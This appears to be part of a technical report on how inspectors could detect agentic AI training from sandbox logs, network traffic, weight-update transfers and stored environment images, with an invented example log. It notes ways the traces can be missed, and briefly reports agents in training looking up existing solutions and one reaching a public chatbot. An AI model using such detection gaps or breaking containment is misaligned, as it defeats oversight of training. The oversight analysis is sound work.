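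Because sandboxes cost so little, a developer has little financial reason to give them up, especially when having too few slows down much more expensive GPUs. The low cost also makes the spending easy for a monitor to overlook. At Amazon's prices, a week on 3,000 B200 GPUs would cost about $10 million, and the sandboxes would add between $170,000 and $400,000.

### What an outsider could see

A visitor would learn little from the floor space that sandbox servers occupy. In the example with 10,000 GPUs, they take up eight racks out of more than 300. Data centers also need ordinary servers to store data, prepare it for training and manage the network, and nothing obvious distinguishes a rack of sandbox servers from a rack of these. The cluster that Amazon's researchers used had 378 CPU servers, but it also ran jobs unrelated to their sandboxes, so counting the servers would not have shown how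 many were used to train agents.

Power measurements for a whole building are no better, because an addition of 1% to 6% could easily be hidden by changes in the GPUs' own consumption. A separate meter on the CPU racks could show when they were busy. It might also show a sudden rise as thousands of sandboxes started, but large software builds and data-processing jobs could cause a similar rise.

Purchases are slightly more informative, because they show how a company's capacity changes over time. A developer that buys more CPU servers whenever it buys GPUs may be preparing to run more sandboxes. Memory often limits how many sandboxes a server can run, so the developer might also favor machines with a lot of memory. But companies buy the same machines for databases and cloud services.

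Tencent's choice of software makes purchases even less distinctive. Tencent isolates its sandboxes with gVisor, which handles their requests to the operating system so that the requests don't go directly to the host machine. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs need direct access to a physical server. A company using gVisor can therefore run sandboxes on the same general-purpose machines as its other software. It can also rent sandboxes from another company and buy no servers.

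Floor space, power and purchases are therefore not enough to reveal agent training on their own. A company could have many CPU servers without training agents, or train agents with few CPU servers by running the sandboxes on its GPU servers or in someone else's data center. The evidence could still help an inspector decide where to look. If a company declares a 3,000-GPU agent run but points to a single small CPU server, the inspector has good reason to ask where the other sandboxes are.

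The sizing method is more useful once the inspector has access to records, because even a small run creates many sandboxes. In one Amazon campaign, 32 runs created about 193,000 sandboxes over 30 hours, or roughly 6,000 per run. Each run used 16 GPUs and lasted 50 learner steps. The servers for one of these runs could fit in less than half a rack, but a complete log would contain thousands of sandbox starts and stops. If the company's log showed only a few hundred, the inspector would know it was incomplete.

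## Reading the records of when sandboxes start, work and stop

The timing in a complete log is at least as informative as the totals. Agent training starts sandboxes in groups, leaves them idle while the model generates text, and grades each attempt when it ends. Anyone with the right records can measure these patterns without reading any commands or files.

### Where the information is

Many companies start and stop containers with Kubernetes, an open-source scheduler that chooses a server for each one. Every request to create or delete a container goes through its API server, which can keep an audit log. Yan and colleagues used such logs for their measurements at Amazon. While a virtual machine is running, the hypervisor, which is the software that runs it, records its processor time, memory and data traffic. The Linux operating system keeps similar records for each container, partly to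 enforce the container's limits.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Container scheduler log | Time of each request, start and deletion; environment image; processors and memory requested; the account that made the request | Activity between start and stop |
| Hypervisor counters | Start and stop of each virtual machine; its processor time, memory use and data traffic | Individual containers inside a virtual machine |
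| Processor and memory accounting | Processor time and memory use of each container, as often as the operator samples them | Who requested the container and for which job |

Which of these a monitor needs depends on how the operator built the system. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so hypervisor counters would combine the activity of many containers. Its gateway between the training software and the sandboxes, however, could log every command. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft Research's open-source framework, in which the Kubernetes API server handles the creation and deletion of sandboxes, but commands go directly to the sandbox. Amazon's system works the same way, and the program that executes commands inside its sandboxes doesn't log requests. In both systems, the scheduler's log would record each sandbox's lifetime but not how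 many commands it ran.

Some operators might not have a central log. *NitroBox*, a sandbox system presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, runs without the central background program that manages containers in ordinary systems. Each sandbox starts and resets independently, which makes creating one about ten times as fast as with Docker, the standard container software. A monitor of such a system might have to rely on each server's own accounting.

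Records from a few servers are a poor substitute for records from the whole cluster, because schedulers spread sandboxes across servers. When Amazon's researchers created 1,000 sandboxes on 375 servers with spreading turned on, no server received more than three. An inspector with the logs of two or three servers would have seen at most nine of the sandboxes and noticed nothing unusual.

Even a scheduler log can reveal content through image names. The image in DeepSeek's sample request is called "sphinx-9658", which identifies the program to be repaired and probably the specific bug. The operator can replace each name with a digest, a code calculated from the image's contents. Amazon used digests in all its campaigns. A monitor can still use digests to recognize sandboxes that start from the same image, which is enough for everything below.

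### Bursts of starts

The training software requests a batch of sandboxes at once because each attempt needs one to begin. According to Huang and colleagues, a typical container job at DeepSeek creates thousands of sandboxes, and the largest jobs request up to 32,000. At the platform's peak rate of about 5,000 creations a second, starting 32,000 sandboxes would take six or seven seconds.

A simple measure of burstiness is

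burst ratio = most starts in any one second / average starts per second

In one Amazon campaign, sandboxes started at an average rate of 1.8 a second and a maximum of 132, a ratio of 73. If the starts had been independent and had the same average rate, only about two seconds in the campaign's 30 hours would have had ten or more. The maximum came when two training runs started together, so a monitor should separate the log by job before calculating the ratio. A single run could also produce a sharp burst, however, and one run started 64 attempts within a second.

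Operators often flatten these peaks because a sudden burst of requests can overwhelm the scheduler. In an Amazon test that allowed ten creations a second, half of 1,000 sandboxes spent at least 50 seconds in the queue. The log of such a burst shows a steady rate of creation for more than a minute and a half, which a one-second count would miss. Repeating the calculation with windows of ten seconds and one minute would catch both sharp peaks and flattened ones.

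A long stretch without large bursts is weak evidence against training, because asynchronous runs such as Amazon's may have only an initial rush.

Stops can also come in bursts. Gao and colleagues start more environments than a training step needs, and can end the unfinished ones once enough attempts are complete. The log would then contain a group of sandboxes that all ended at the same moment but had done very different amounts of work.

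### Idle time and uneven lifetimes

After the start, a sandbox mostly waits for the model. Amazon measured how much of a sandbox's life this waiting took up (74% to 91%), whereas DeepSeek measured how much of the requested processor capacity sandboxes used (5% or less for about 90% of them). A monitor can calculate both quantities from processor accounting:

idle share = 1 − (seconds with processor activity / lifetime in seconds)

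average use = processor-seconds used / (processors requested × lifetime in seconds)

If a developer requests four processors for a sandbox, and it fully uses just one of them for a fifth of its lifetime, its idle share is 80% and its average processor use is 5%. Average use can therefore be low simply because the developer requested more processors than the task needed.

Idleness alone is also unremarkable, since forgotten containers are idle too. Agent work is more distinctive because activity keeps returning. Huang and colleagues describe three phases. First, the sandbox is busy preparing its tools and dependencies. Short bursts of processor use then alternate with gaps while the model writes its next command. Demand can rise again at the end, when tests check the result. Memory use stays up throughout because the sandbox must keep its files and running programs ready. The number of bursts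 and the lengths of the gaps describe this pattern much better than an average does.

The monitor counts a burst when processor use passes a threshold. Amazon's scheduler checks every two seconds that each sandbox still responds, and replying uses a little processor time, so too low a threshold would make every sandbox appear permanently busy. A threshold set too high would miss quick commands such as listing a directory.

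Sandboxes also last a long time because they go through many rounds of waiting and working. DeepSeek's median microVM lasts 15.5 minutes and its median container 17.4 minutes. For both types, the longest-lived 1% last more than ten times the median. Some attempts take far more turns than others. In every step of Alibaba's Qoder run, the attempt with the most turns had more than 40 times the average number. Interruptions can also add to the longest lifetimes, because DeepSeek keeps the sandbox of an unfinished attempt until the attempt can continue.

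Sandboxes that start within seconds of one another but finish over minutes or hours are a useful sign of work that depends on a model's choices. But DeepSeek's figures combine training with evaluation, so they do not describe training alone.

Short logs badly distort estimates of how long sandboxes last. If a ten-minute log began when DeepSeek's containers started, more than half of them would still be running when it ended. The median would be far too low if the monitor counted only the finished ones. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects this by treating each sandbox that is still running as having lasted at least as long as the log covers. With a full day of records, the correction would be small.

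### Repeated images and grading sandboxes

Amazon's runs used GRPO with eight attempts per task and one image for each task, so requests for the same image tended to arrive in groups. To measure repetition, a monitor can list every request for an image that the run has used before and calculate

repetition = repeat requests within ten seconds of the previous one / all repeat requests

In one Amazon campaign, about 80% of requests came within ten seconds of the previous request for the same image. If a run sent requests in simultaneous groups of eight and nothing else used the image, the share would be 87.5%, because each group has seven short gaps, followed by a long one before the run returns to the task. The average run in that campaign made about 250 requests for each of its 24 images. If it had spread them at random over ten hours, only about 7% would have come within ten seconds of the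 previous one.

DeepSeek's records are less repetitive. The median container image served only three sandboxes in a job, and the median microVM image served one. One possible reason is that the figures include evaluations, which may attempt each task only once. Either way, a monitor who searched DeepSeek's logs for groups of eight might miss a lot of training.

The same images should appear again when attempts end. Amazon extracts the agent's changes, applies them in a new sandbox from the same image, and runs the tests there. Unlike the agent's sandbox, a grading sandbox like this starts near the end of an attempt and runs its tests without waiting for a model. A monitor can measure this pairing by calculating the share of agents' sandboxes for which another sandbox with the same image starts within, say, 30 seconds of the attempt's end.

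Amazon's current software keeps the agent's sandbox open during grading, but the version used in the campaigns closed it before grading. The monitor should therefore measure from the end of the agent's activity, regardless of when the sandbox closes.

Agent sandboxes and grading sandboxes also don't always pair one to one. Amazon's four campaigns created between 1.4 and 1.6 grading sandboxes for every agent's sandbox, since one attempt can use two. Starting grading sandboxes in advance makes the pairs even harder to recognize from their timing. In one test, Amazon's system started 891 grading sandboxes this way. It used 441 of them, many more than once, to fill 789 requests, and never used the other 450.

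The log may contain no grading sandboxes if the developer grades attempts elsewhere, as Alibaba does, or in the agent's own sandbox. DeepSeek's newest training setup also creates pairs, but the second container manages the agent's sandbox during the attempt. A monitor who counted pairs without checking when each container started could mistake this manager for a grader.

### Sandboxes that pause with a GPU job

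Unlike these patterns, DeepSeek's handling of interruptions connects a sandbox to a particular group of accelerators. The company routinely interrupts training jobs to give their GPUs to other work. The training software then signals the sandbox platform to pause all of the interrupted job's sandboxes. This frees memory but keeps each attempt intact, and a paused sandbox resumes when it next receives a request.

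Containers and microVMs leave different traces of a pause. To pause a container, the platform freezes all its running processes and moves much of their memory to disk, so the container's processor time stops increasing and its memory use falls. To pause a microVM, the platform saves a snapshot and shuts the machine down, and later starts a new one from the snapshot. A monitor who didn't link the records of the two machines would count one long attempt as two short ones.

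With the GPU scheduler's log alongside, the calculation is simple:

coupling = the job's sandboxes that pause within ten seconds of the interruption / the job's sandboxes open at the time

The monitor should repeat this at random moments to learn how often sandboxes pause for other reasons. A value close to 1 at each interruption and close to 0 at the random moments would be strong evidence that the sandboxes were linked to the job. It would not show that the job was changing a model's weights, because an interrupted evaluation could leave the same record.

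Amazon's records may contain an even more direct link between sandboxes and their training job. Kubernetes can store an owner for each container, and Amazon names the training job's main container as the owner of the job's sandboxes. If that container disappears, Kubernetes deletes the sandboxes. An inspector could group sandboxes by training job using this field alone, provided the operator filled it in honestly.

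Weight synchronization might also be visible without any interruption. If it pauses text generation, as at Alibaba, waiting sandboxes get no new commands, so processor activity across all the job's sandboxes should fall for several seconds and then recover. This drop would be hard to distinguish from ordinary waits in a single sandbox, but it could stand out in the total for thousands. Nobody has published a measurement of it.

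### Counting turns

Training that uses sandboxes only to grade finished programs can also start sandboxes in large batches. But the model doesn't get the results back for a second try, so the number of turns in each sandbox is the best way to distinguish this kind of training from agentic training.

If the operator logs commands, the monitor can count them. Otherwise, it can count separate bursts of processor activity as a rough substitute, though a program that pauses halfway through looks like two commands, and commands in quick succession look like one. A command log can also overcount, because one step by the model can cause several requests. Amazon's editing tool, for example, reads and checks a whole file before changing it. These errors matter little if the monitor only needs to distinguish one turn from forty.

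In Alibaba's production clusters, Gao and colleagues found that tasks fell into two groups, with either fewer than five turns or more than ten. A monitor could use that gap as a starting point:

| Typical turns in agents' sandboxes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Running code to grade a finished answer |
| 2 to 10 | Unclear; could be mathematics with a calculation tool, or short agent tasks |
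| More than 10 | An agent working in an environment |

The boundaries are not firm. Gao and colleagues call both of their groups agentic, and their list of agentic tasks includes a game with a single turn. WebShop, a simulated online shop used to train web agents, takes 5 to 30 turns, which spans the gap. Alibaba's gap therefore separates long tasks from short ones, and only the extremes give much evidence of whether the model is learning to act.

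Grading sandboxes can distort the turn count. They made up 59% to 61% of all sandboxes in Amazon's four campaigns. If each one runs its tests in a single command, the median across the whole log is one turn, and a run full of long coding attempts looks like plain code grading. The monitor has to identify the grading sandboxes by their timing and steady processor use, and remove them before taking the median.

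Some code grading leaves no starts or stops to count. DeepSeek runs short, self-contained programs in existing containers, then cleans up the containers and reuses them. The log would show a few long-lived containers with frequent bursts of activity. A monitor could easily mistake the bursts in one container for an agent's hundreds of turns, although each burst may belong to a different answer.

### Browsers, desktops and phones

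Most published measurements come from agents that type commands. Agents that click through a graphical interface need a different environment, and their records could look quite different.

DeepSeek generally uses microVMs for tasks that involve operating a computer. Android phones and other complete operating systems run in full virtual machines, which have the highest overhead of its sandbox types. The hypervisor's counters are the natural record for these. The lifetimes and idle time of full virtual machines are unknown because Huang and colleagues give no measurements for them. But a browser can run on the same service as a coding agent. Peng and colleagues used one Kubernetes sandbox service to train agents for software repair, web browsing and office work, and its scheduler log would have the same format for all three.

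Idle periods are probably harder to recognize because a web page can run scripts while the model decides where to click, and a phone's operating system runs background tasks. Processor use might never fall close to zero, which would make it difficult to count turns from bursts of processor use. The monitor may need records of when the system took screenshots or sent clicks, if the operator keeps them.

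Repetition and pairing could also become weaker signals. Hundreds of different browsing tasks can start from the same browser image, so a shared image wouldn't mean a shared task. If a second model grades the attempt from its final screenshot, the developer doesn't need a grading sandbox. Bursts of starts and pauses that coincide with a GPU job should remain visible despite these changes, because they depend on how the developer runs the training rather than on what the agent does.

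### Reading a ten-minute log

The following log is invented. It combines a Kubernetes audit log, processor accounting sampled once a second and the GPU scheduler's record of interruptions. The letters stand for image digests.

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 10:00:05–10:00:08 | 32 sandboxes start, eight each from images A, B, C and D; 11 start in the busiest second |
| 10:00:08–10:06:00 | The 32 alternate between short bursts and longer gaps; 12 stop at various times, each followed within five seconds by a new sandbox from the same image |
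| 10:06:00 | The GPU scheduler interrupts job 71; the 20 remaining sandboxes freeze within four seconds |
| 10:07:30 | Job 71 resumes, and the 20 sandboxes soon become active again |
| 10:07:30–10:10:00 | 14 more stop, each followed by a new sandbox in the same way; six are still open at the end |
| Throughout | 120 sandboxes start from image P, one every five seconds; each has a single burst of activity and stops after about eight seconds |

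The log contains 178 starts: the 32 original sandboxes, 26 that follow them and 120 from image P. A monitor should separate image P from the others before calculating anything. The 58 starts from images A to D average 0.097 a second, so their burst ratio is about 114. Image P's ratio is 5, the lowest possible with one start every five seconds. With so few events, the exact ratios mean little, but the two groups clearly differ.

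Suppose one of the original sandboxes requested two processors, lasted 300 seconds and had 22 bursts of activity, or roughly 22 turns. The bursts covered 45 seconds and used 36 processor-seconds. Its idle share is 1 − 45/300, or 85%, and its average use is 36/(2 × 300), or 6%. If the other 31 are similar, all 32 belong in the top group for turns. The median for the whole log would still be one turn, because 146 of the 178 sandboxes had a single burst.

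Six of the 32 sandboxes are still open, but more than half have finished, so the median lifetime is measurable. If the 16th and 17th sandboxes to finish stopped at about 10:08:20, the median is roughly 8 minutes 15 seconds, including a 90-second pause.

Repetition is lower than at Amazon. Images A to D have 54 repeat requests, and 28 of these, all in the initial groups, started within ten seconds of another sandbox from the same image. If four of the later sandboxes did too, the share is 32/54, or 59%. A longer log with several rounds of attempts would give a better estimate. Pairing is complete because a new sandbox followed each of the 26 stops. Steady processor use in the new sandboxes would support the idea that they are running tests.

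The interruption is the most useful event in the log because all 20 open sandboxes from images A to D froze when job 71 did, while those from image P kept starting every five seconds. The monitor can reasonably conclude that job 71 was running a model through long tasks, eight attempts at a time, and grading the results. The image P sandboxes look like code grading, but nothing connects them to a model. It is still unclear whether job 71 was training or evaluating the model, so the monitor should next ask for the job's GPU telemetry and look for backward passes and weight updates.

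## Reading the traffic between sandboxes and accelerators

Network records can help show whether a job that uses sandboxes is training a model or only evaluating it. In training, the learner has to get new weights to the accelerators that generate the model's responses, and if these are on other machines, the weights cross the network. Commands and their output often cross it too, but they involve far less data.

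### Four paths

In Alibaba's system, a small controller program runs each attempt. It sends a command to the sandbox, receives the output, and sends the history of the attempt so far to a proxy. The proxy forwards this history to the generation accelerators and returns the model's next command. When the attempt ends, its record goes to a grading service and then, with the reward, to a buffer where the learner collects its training data. Gao and colleagues have the learner write its updated weights to a store in ordinary server memory, in pieces of about 1 GB, and the generation accelerators fetch them from there.

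Other developers connect the same parts differently. Amazon's controllers are part of the training job and contact each sandbox directly. DeepSeek used to run its controllers on the GPU servers, but since its V4.1 model it has run them on the sandbox platform. The traffic between the GPU servers and the sandbox platform used to consist of commands and output, so it probably now consists mainly of requests to the model.

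The learner's incoming traffic also varies between systems. Alibaba's learner waits for a full batch of attempts, so a monitor would see one large delivery per training step. Zhang and colleagues' Venus RL sends each group of attempts to the learner as soon as the group is finished, which would show up as many small deliveries.

### What encryption leaves visible

A flow record summarizes one network connection. It gives the two addresses, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent in each direction. Encryption hides the commands, code and weights, but not these details. A monitor could therefore study flow records without access to the developer's model or data, provided it could trust the devices that produced them.

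The alternation of short commands and waits for the model also shows in the connection between a controller and a sandbox. If the controller opens a new connection for each command, the monitor can estimate the number of turns by counting connections. If it keeps one connection open, the flow record may contain only the totals for the whole attempt. The monitor would then need more detailed records, such as the time and size of each packet, to recover the turns.

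How much a monitor can learn from the addresses depends on the system. Every sandbox at Amazon has its own address, so a monitor could count how many a training job is in contact with at any moment. It would also need the scheduler's log, because new sandboxes can reuse old addresses. At DeepSeek, a program on each server receives the requests for all the sandboxes there and passes them on inside the machine. A switch outside the server would record the same address whether the server held one container or 3,200.

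Some commands never reach the network. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes an NVIDIA system in which the training software sends a task to a separate server and gets back a finished attempt with its reward. That server runs the sandbox and passes commands to it through the machine's operating system. A monitor watching the training software would see one request and one reply per attempt, but not the turns in between. The server still has to request each command from the model, so if the model runs on another machine, the turns are visible on that connection.

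### Kilobytes and gigabytes

In Gao and colleagues' tests, the largest exchange with an environment was 2.7 MB and the largest grading call was 5.2 MB. The 61 GB of weights in their 32-billion-parameter model took 127 seconds to push from the learner's cluster to the store, or about 3.8 gigabits a second. (The paper doesn't explain why this took so much longer than the 9 to 30 seconds in a separate test.)

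The text of all the attempts together is still small. Each training step used 512 attempts, with a maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, averaging roughly four characters in English, or four bytes. If every attempt reached the maximum length and the system sent its text once:

512 attempts × 32,768 tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 67 MB

One copy of the weights is about 900 times larger.

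This calculation understates the traffic between the controller and the accelerators, because Alibaba's controller resends the history at every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the controller sends (*T* + 1)/2 times the final length of an attempt with *T* turns. For 40 turns, that is 20.5 × 67 MB, or about 1.4 GB. The weight copy is still 44 times larger, and it would be 59 times larger with 30 turns or 36 times larger with 50. The sandbox's own connection doesn't carry the repeated text, because the sandbox receives each command only once.

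The comparison also leaves out most of the weight traffic. Each running copy of the 32-billion-parameter model occupied four GPUs, so 96 generation GPUs would hold 24 copies. If every copy fetched a full set of weights from the store, weight traffic would total about 1.5 TB per training step.

A monitor is therefore unlikely to recognize sandbox traffic by its volume. The number of exchanges is more distinctive. 512 attempts of 40 turns each produce about 20,000 exchanges, averaging only 3 KB each. The real number could be higher, since Gao and colleagues mention hundreds to thousands of exchanges per attempt.

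Timing could also link the sandboxes to particular accelerators. Shortly after a sandbox returns its output, a request should reach the generation accelerators, and soon after they reply, the sandbox should receive a new command. One such sequence could be a coincidence, but thousands involving the same sandboxes and accelerators would be hard to explain without a link between them. Nobody appears to have tested this on records from a real cluster, where a proxy that combines many requests could make the matching harder.

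When a sandbox starts, the server may load gigabytes of files from storage, which can easily be more data than the agent later sends and receives. Attributing all the traffic at the sandbox servers to agents would therefore overstate how much traffic they generate.

### Weight copies as a sign of training

The clearest network sign of training is a large transfer of model weights from the learner to all the generation accelerators after every update. Full copies are the same size each time, and that size can be used to estimate the number of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a 61 GB copy implies roughly 30 billion parameters. The interval between copies shows how long a training step takes. An ordinary AI service also loads weights whenever it starts a server, but not on a regular schedule.

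Repeated copies of new weights can distinguish training from evaluation, which sandbox traffic alone cannot do. They don't show that the model is an agent, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems needs the same copies. To identify agent training, a monitor would have to find that the same accelerators regularly receive new weights and have long sequences of exchanges with sandboxes.

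The monitor also needs records from the right network. Alibaba's two GPU clusters are connected by Ethernet, which can produce ordinary flow records. Within each cluster, weights travel over InfiniBand or NVLink, which are faster but generally don't produce such records. A monitor with only the Ethernet records would see the learner's transfer to the store but could miss the 24 copies that follow. InfiniBand switches count the bytes through each port, however, and those counts might be enough to reveal a simultaneous burst to many machines.

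Copies of the model's weights are easier to notice when they travel between sites. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a training run spread across several sites, in which sending 62 GB of weights took an average of 14 minutes per round. That is about 0.6 gigabits a second over connections that leave the building.

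### Sharing the same machines

The weight copy may not cross the network at all if the learner and the generation software take turns on the same GPUs. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this time-sharing in *SparseRL-Sync* and note that the weights then typically stay within one machine.

Other heavy traffic may remain, because a learner that occupies several machines has to combine their gradients, the calculations of how each weight should change. Miahi and Belilovsky put the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model at 128 GB, and exchanging them among four groups of training GPUs moves hundreds of gigabytes per round. This traffic would reveal training, but it wouldn't distinguish agent training from pre-training or ordinary fine-tuning, which produce the same kind of exchange. A learner small enough to fit in one server, like most of Amazon's, may not produce this traffic.

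Network records are more useful when the learner and generation run on separate accelerators. When they share GPUs, a monitor could instead use chip telemetry to attribute all the GPUs to a training job.

### Sending only the changes

Most of the weights don't need to be sent, which is a bigger problem for the monitor. The learner usually stores each weight in a precise 32-bit format, but the generation accelerators use a rounded 16-bit version called BF16. A weight has to change by about 1/256 of its size before the rounded value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. In reinforcement learning, a typical update is around 0.000003, or 26 times too small. The learner adds up these small changes, but it may take many steps before the rounded value changes and has to be sent.

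Miahi and Belilovsky measured this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. About 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next. Their method sends only the changed values and their positions, which reduces the update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB. The generation accelerators end up with exactly the same weights as they would from a full copy.

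Hu and colleagues found the same effect in agentic reinforcement learning. In a 30-billion-parameter model, an average of 0.70% of the rounded weights, or about 210 million, changed at each synchronization, compared with about 0.60% in four other kinds of reinforcement learning. With two bytes for each value and an assumed four for its position, the update would be about 1.3 GB, compared with 60 GB for a full copy. After compression, updates for models with 8 to 671 billion parameters were 60 to 101 times smaller than full copies.

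Applying these ratios to Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model changes the comparison considerably:

| Traffic in one training step | Volume |
|---|---|
| Text of 512 attempts, sent once | 67 MB |
| The same text, with the history resent over 40 turns | 1.4 GB |
| Full weights, learner to store | 61 GB |
| Full weights, store to 24 copies of the model | 1.5 TB |
| Changed weights only, learner to store | 0.6–1 GB |
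| Changed weights only, store to 24 copies of the model | 15–24 GB |

The learner's update can now be smaller than the total text going to the accelerators, so a monitor who looked only for the heaviest traffic could miss the update.

Even a 0.6 GB update is more than 200 times the size of the largest exchange between an agent and its environment in Gao and colleagues' tests. Every copy of the model needs the same update at about the same time, once per step. A monitor should therefore look for repeated, simultaneous deliveries of similar size to many accelerators, even if they are too small to be full copies. At least one full copy is necessary at the start, because a list of changes is useless without the weights it applies to.

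Estimating the model's size becomes much harder, because the share of weights that change depends on the number format. In Hu and colleagues' tests, that share was 2.4% for a different 16-bit format and less than 0.07% for an 8-bit one. The share also fell during training.

Small updates make it practical to put the learner and the generation accelerators in different data centers. In Miahi and Belilovsky's 7-billion-parameter example, keeping the accelerators busy 90% of the time required a connection of about 20 gigabits a second when sending full copies of the model, but only 0.2 gigabits a second when sending just the changes. They also tested the method over the public internet. If a developer splits the hardware this way, an inspector with access to only one of the buildings could find a learner without generation accelerators, or generation accelerators without a learner.

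Companies have already begun to send only the changes to a model. Hu and colleagues' comparison of six systems, published in May 2026, lists this technique in three, including the one behind Composer 2, a commercial coding model. The other three sent full copies. One of them was slime, an open-source training framework, but *AReaL-DTE* (2026), published in August, reports that slime can now send changes through stored files. A network monitor would show this as one server writing a file and many others reading it. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) proposes compressed updates for agentic training of trillion-parameter models.

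Developers with fast networks have less reason to switch, since copying the weights already takes them little time. Two of the systems in Hu and colleagues' comparison could send about a terabyte of full weights in 20 seconds or less. Large copies will therefore probably remain common inside well-connected data centers, but their absence is not good evidence that no training is happening.

### Where a monitor could stand

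DeepSeek's gateway is an obvious place to watch sandboxes, because the company's GPU servers can reach them only through it. Huang and colleagues report that the gateway carries every request to create a sandbox or run a command, as well as the output. A monitor there could observe both sides of the exchange without collecting records from each of the 160 servers in the unit.

The gateway is a group of interchangeable servers, so the monitor would need records from all of them. These servers don't keep information about individual sandboxes, so someone would have to log the requests as they arrive. Each request identifies its sandbox, including the server it runs on. But training and evaluation use the same gateway, and new weights are copied from one group of GPUs to another without passing through it. To distinguish training from evaluation, the monitor would also need records from the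 GPU side.

Alibaba's design has different points of concentration:

| Place | What passes through it | What a monitor there would miss |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's gateway | Requests to create sandboxes, commands, output | Weight copies, files that sandboxes load from storage |
| Alibaba's model proxy | Requests for the model's next command, and its replies | Weight copies, sandbox starts |
| Alibaba's weight store | New weights on their way between clusters | All sandbox activity |
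| The data center's internet connection | Downloads, use of outside services, links to other sites | Everything that stays inside |

A monitor at the proxy and the weight store together would see the two most important signs, many-turn generation and regular new weights.

Amazon has no single gateway, partly for performance reasons. In an earlier version of its system, Yan and colleagues routed each connection through an additional Kubernetes component. Even with a sandbox already running, the median wait for the first successful command was 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds over direct connections. Without a single gateway, a monitor would have to collect flow records from the cloud network or from each server. Amazon's current rules allow only the training job's containers and the host machine to contact a sandbox's command program, so the address at the other end of a command connection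 should identify the job.

### Traffic to the internet

Sandboxes may also contact the outside world, although developers often restrict this. DeepSeek gives each sandbox a list of permitted services, such as a particular source of software packages, and a filter in the operating system rejects everything else. The training software can change the list between stages of a task. For coding tasks, Amazon blocks all outgoing connections by default, except replies to the training job. NVIDIA's system can turn off a sandbox's external network.

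Blocking all outgoing traffic can make grading less accurate. Amazon checked 500 known correct solutions to coding tasks under different conditions, and 11 received a different verdict when outgoing traffic was blocked. A developer might reasonably allow some internet access to avoid training on wrong rewards, and agents that learn to use live websites need it too. The amount of outside traffic is therefore a poor measure of whether a sandbox belongs to a training run.

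The destinations can be more informative. If hundreds of sandboxes contact the same few package services within seconds of starting, they are probably preparing similar tasks. Rejected connections are also worth recording because they can show that an agent is trying to go beyond its task. Huang and colleagues report that some of DeepSeek's agents used network services to look for existing solutions to their assigned problems. In the September incident at OpenAI, an agent in training reached a public chatbot. Records of outgoing traffic would help a monitor discover containment failures, but they would not distinguish training from evaluation.

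A monitor should also check the traffic instead of relying on the developer's settings. In a live test at Amazon, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because the software that created them had not installed the block. Amazon's system now applies the label only if it also installs the block.

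## Reading what is stored: environment images, snapshots and trajectories

Network traffic is lost unless someone records it at the time, but stored files can outlast a training run. Environment images take up by far the most space, but developers use the same kinds of images for training and evaluation. Trajectories are tiny by comparison, but they can be much better evidence of training because they may contain numbers with little use outside it.

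### DeepSeek's 134 TB of environments

DeepSeek assembles an environment from up to three kinds of parts. A base image contains the operating system and general software such as Python, a workspace contains the code and dependencies for one task, and toolkits contain programs that the agent uses. Huang and colleagues list what the platform used in one week in early 2026:

| Sandbox type | Base images | Workspaces | Snapshots | Total size |
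|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 11,266 | 102,171 | none listed | 82.8 TB |
| MicroVMs | 2 | 53,590 | 4,889 | 50.9 TB |

The platform also used 103 toolkits that week. The total of about 134 TB is far more than a sandbox server can hold, but it would fill less than half of one of DeepSeek's storage servers. The company has tens of these, with 300 TB each.

Most images serve only a few sandboxes in a job because each task needs its own version of some code, with matching dependencies and tests. Nine out of ten container images serve no more than 28 sandboxes per job, and nine out of ten microVM images serve no more than three. Cloud platforms that run short functions typically start many copies from a few images. Having many images that each serve few sandboxes is therefore a reasonable sign of agent work, although the work could be either evaluation or training.

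The total size is a poor guide to the number of tasks. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, compared several collections of software-repair tasks:

| Collection | Tasks | Code repositories | Storage | Storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, one image per task | 2,400 | 11 | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| SWE-bench Verified, one image per task | 500 | 12 | 605 GB | 1.2 GB |
| SWE-smith, shared images | 50,000 | 128 | 295 GB | 5.9 MB |
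| SWE-Mirror, shared images | 60,000 | 40 | 100 GB | 1.6 MB |
| SWE-smith, no container images | 50,000 | 128 | 13.5 GB | 0.27 MB |

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an evaluation set, take up twice as much space as the 50,000 tasks in SWE-smith. The last row is Yuan and colleagues' method, which replaces container images with small Python environments and uses about 5% of the storage. Models they trained this way improved about as much as those trained with containers.

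Web environments can shrink even more. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) ran eight environments at once on a set of simulated websites and reduced the storage each one added from 6,757 MiB to 13 MiB, probably by having them share one prepared copy of the sites. A developer who wants to save money can therefore remove most of this trace without trying to hide anything.

### Reading a few percent of an image

Copying a whole image to a server is usually wasteful. In the images that DeepSeek sampled, sandboxes read between 4.2% (JavaScript) and 13.3% (Go) of the data. They read 6% of a 6 GB Python image, or 360 MB.

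DeepSeek therefore keeps the data for container images in central storage and fetches each part when a sandbox needs it. Each server gets a local copy of the file listings in advance, and anything the agent writes goes to the server's own disk. The storage system's records should show large reads from many different images, most of which no sandbox ever reads in full.

Huang and colleagues tested this by starting 8,192 containers on ten servers:

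| Loading method | Time to finish all tasks | Data written per server |
|---|---|---|
| Download and unpack whole images first | more than 60 minutes | more than 1,600 GB |
| Load parts when needed | about 35 minutes | about 700 GB |
| Images already on the server | about 35 minutes | about 600 GB |

The last row gives a rough estimate of how much the tasks themselves write, about 730 MB per container. Loading images in parts adds only 100 GB per server to that, while loading whole images adds at least 1,000 GB. A monitor looking for a huge burst of disk writes would find one only if the developer used the older method of loading whole images.

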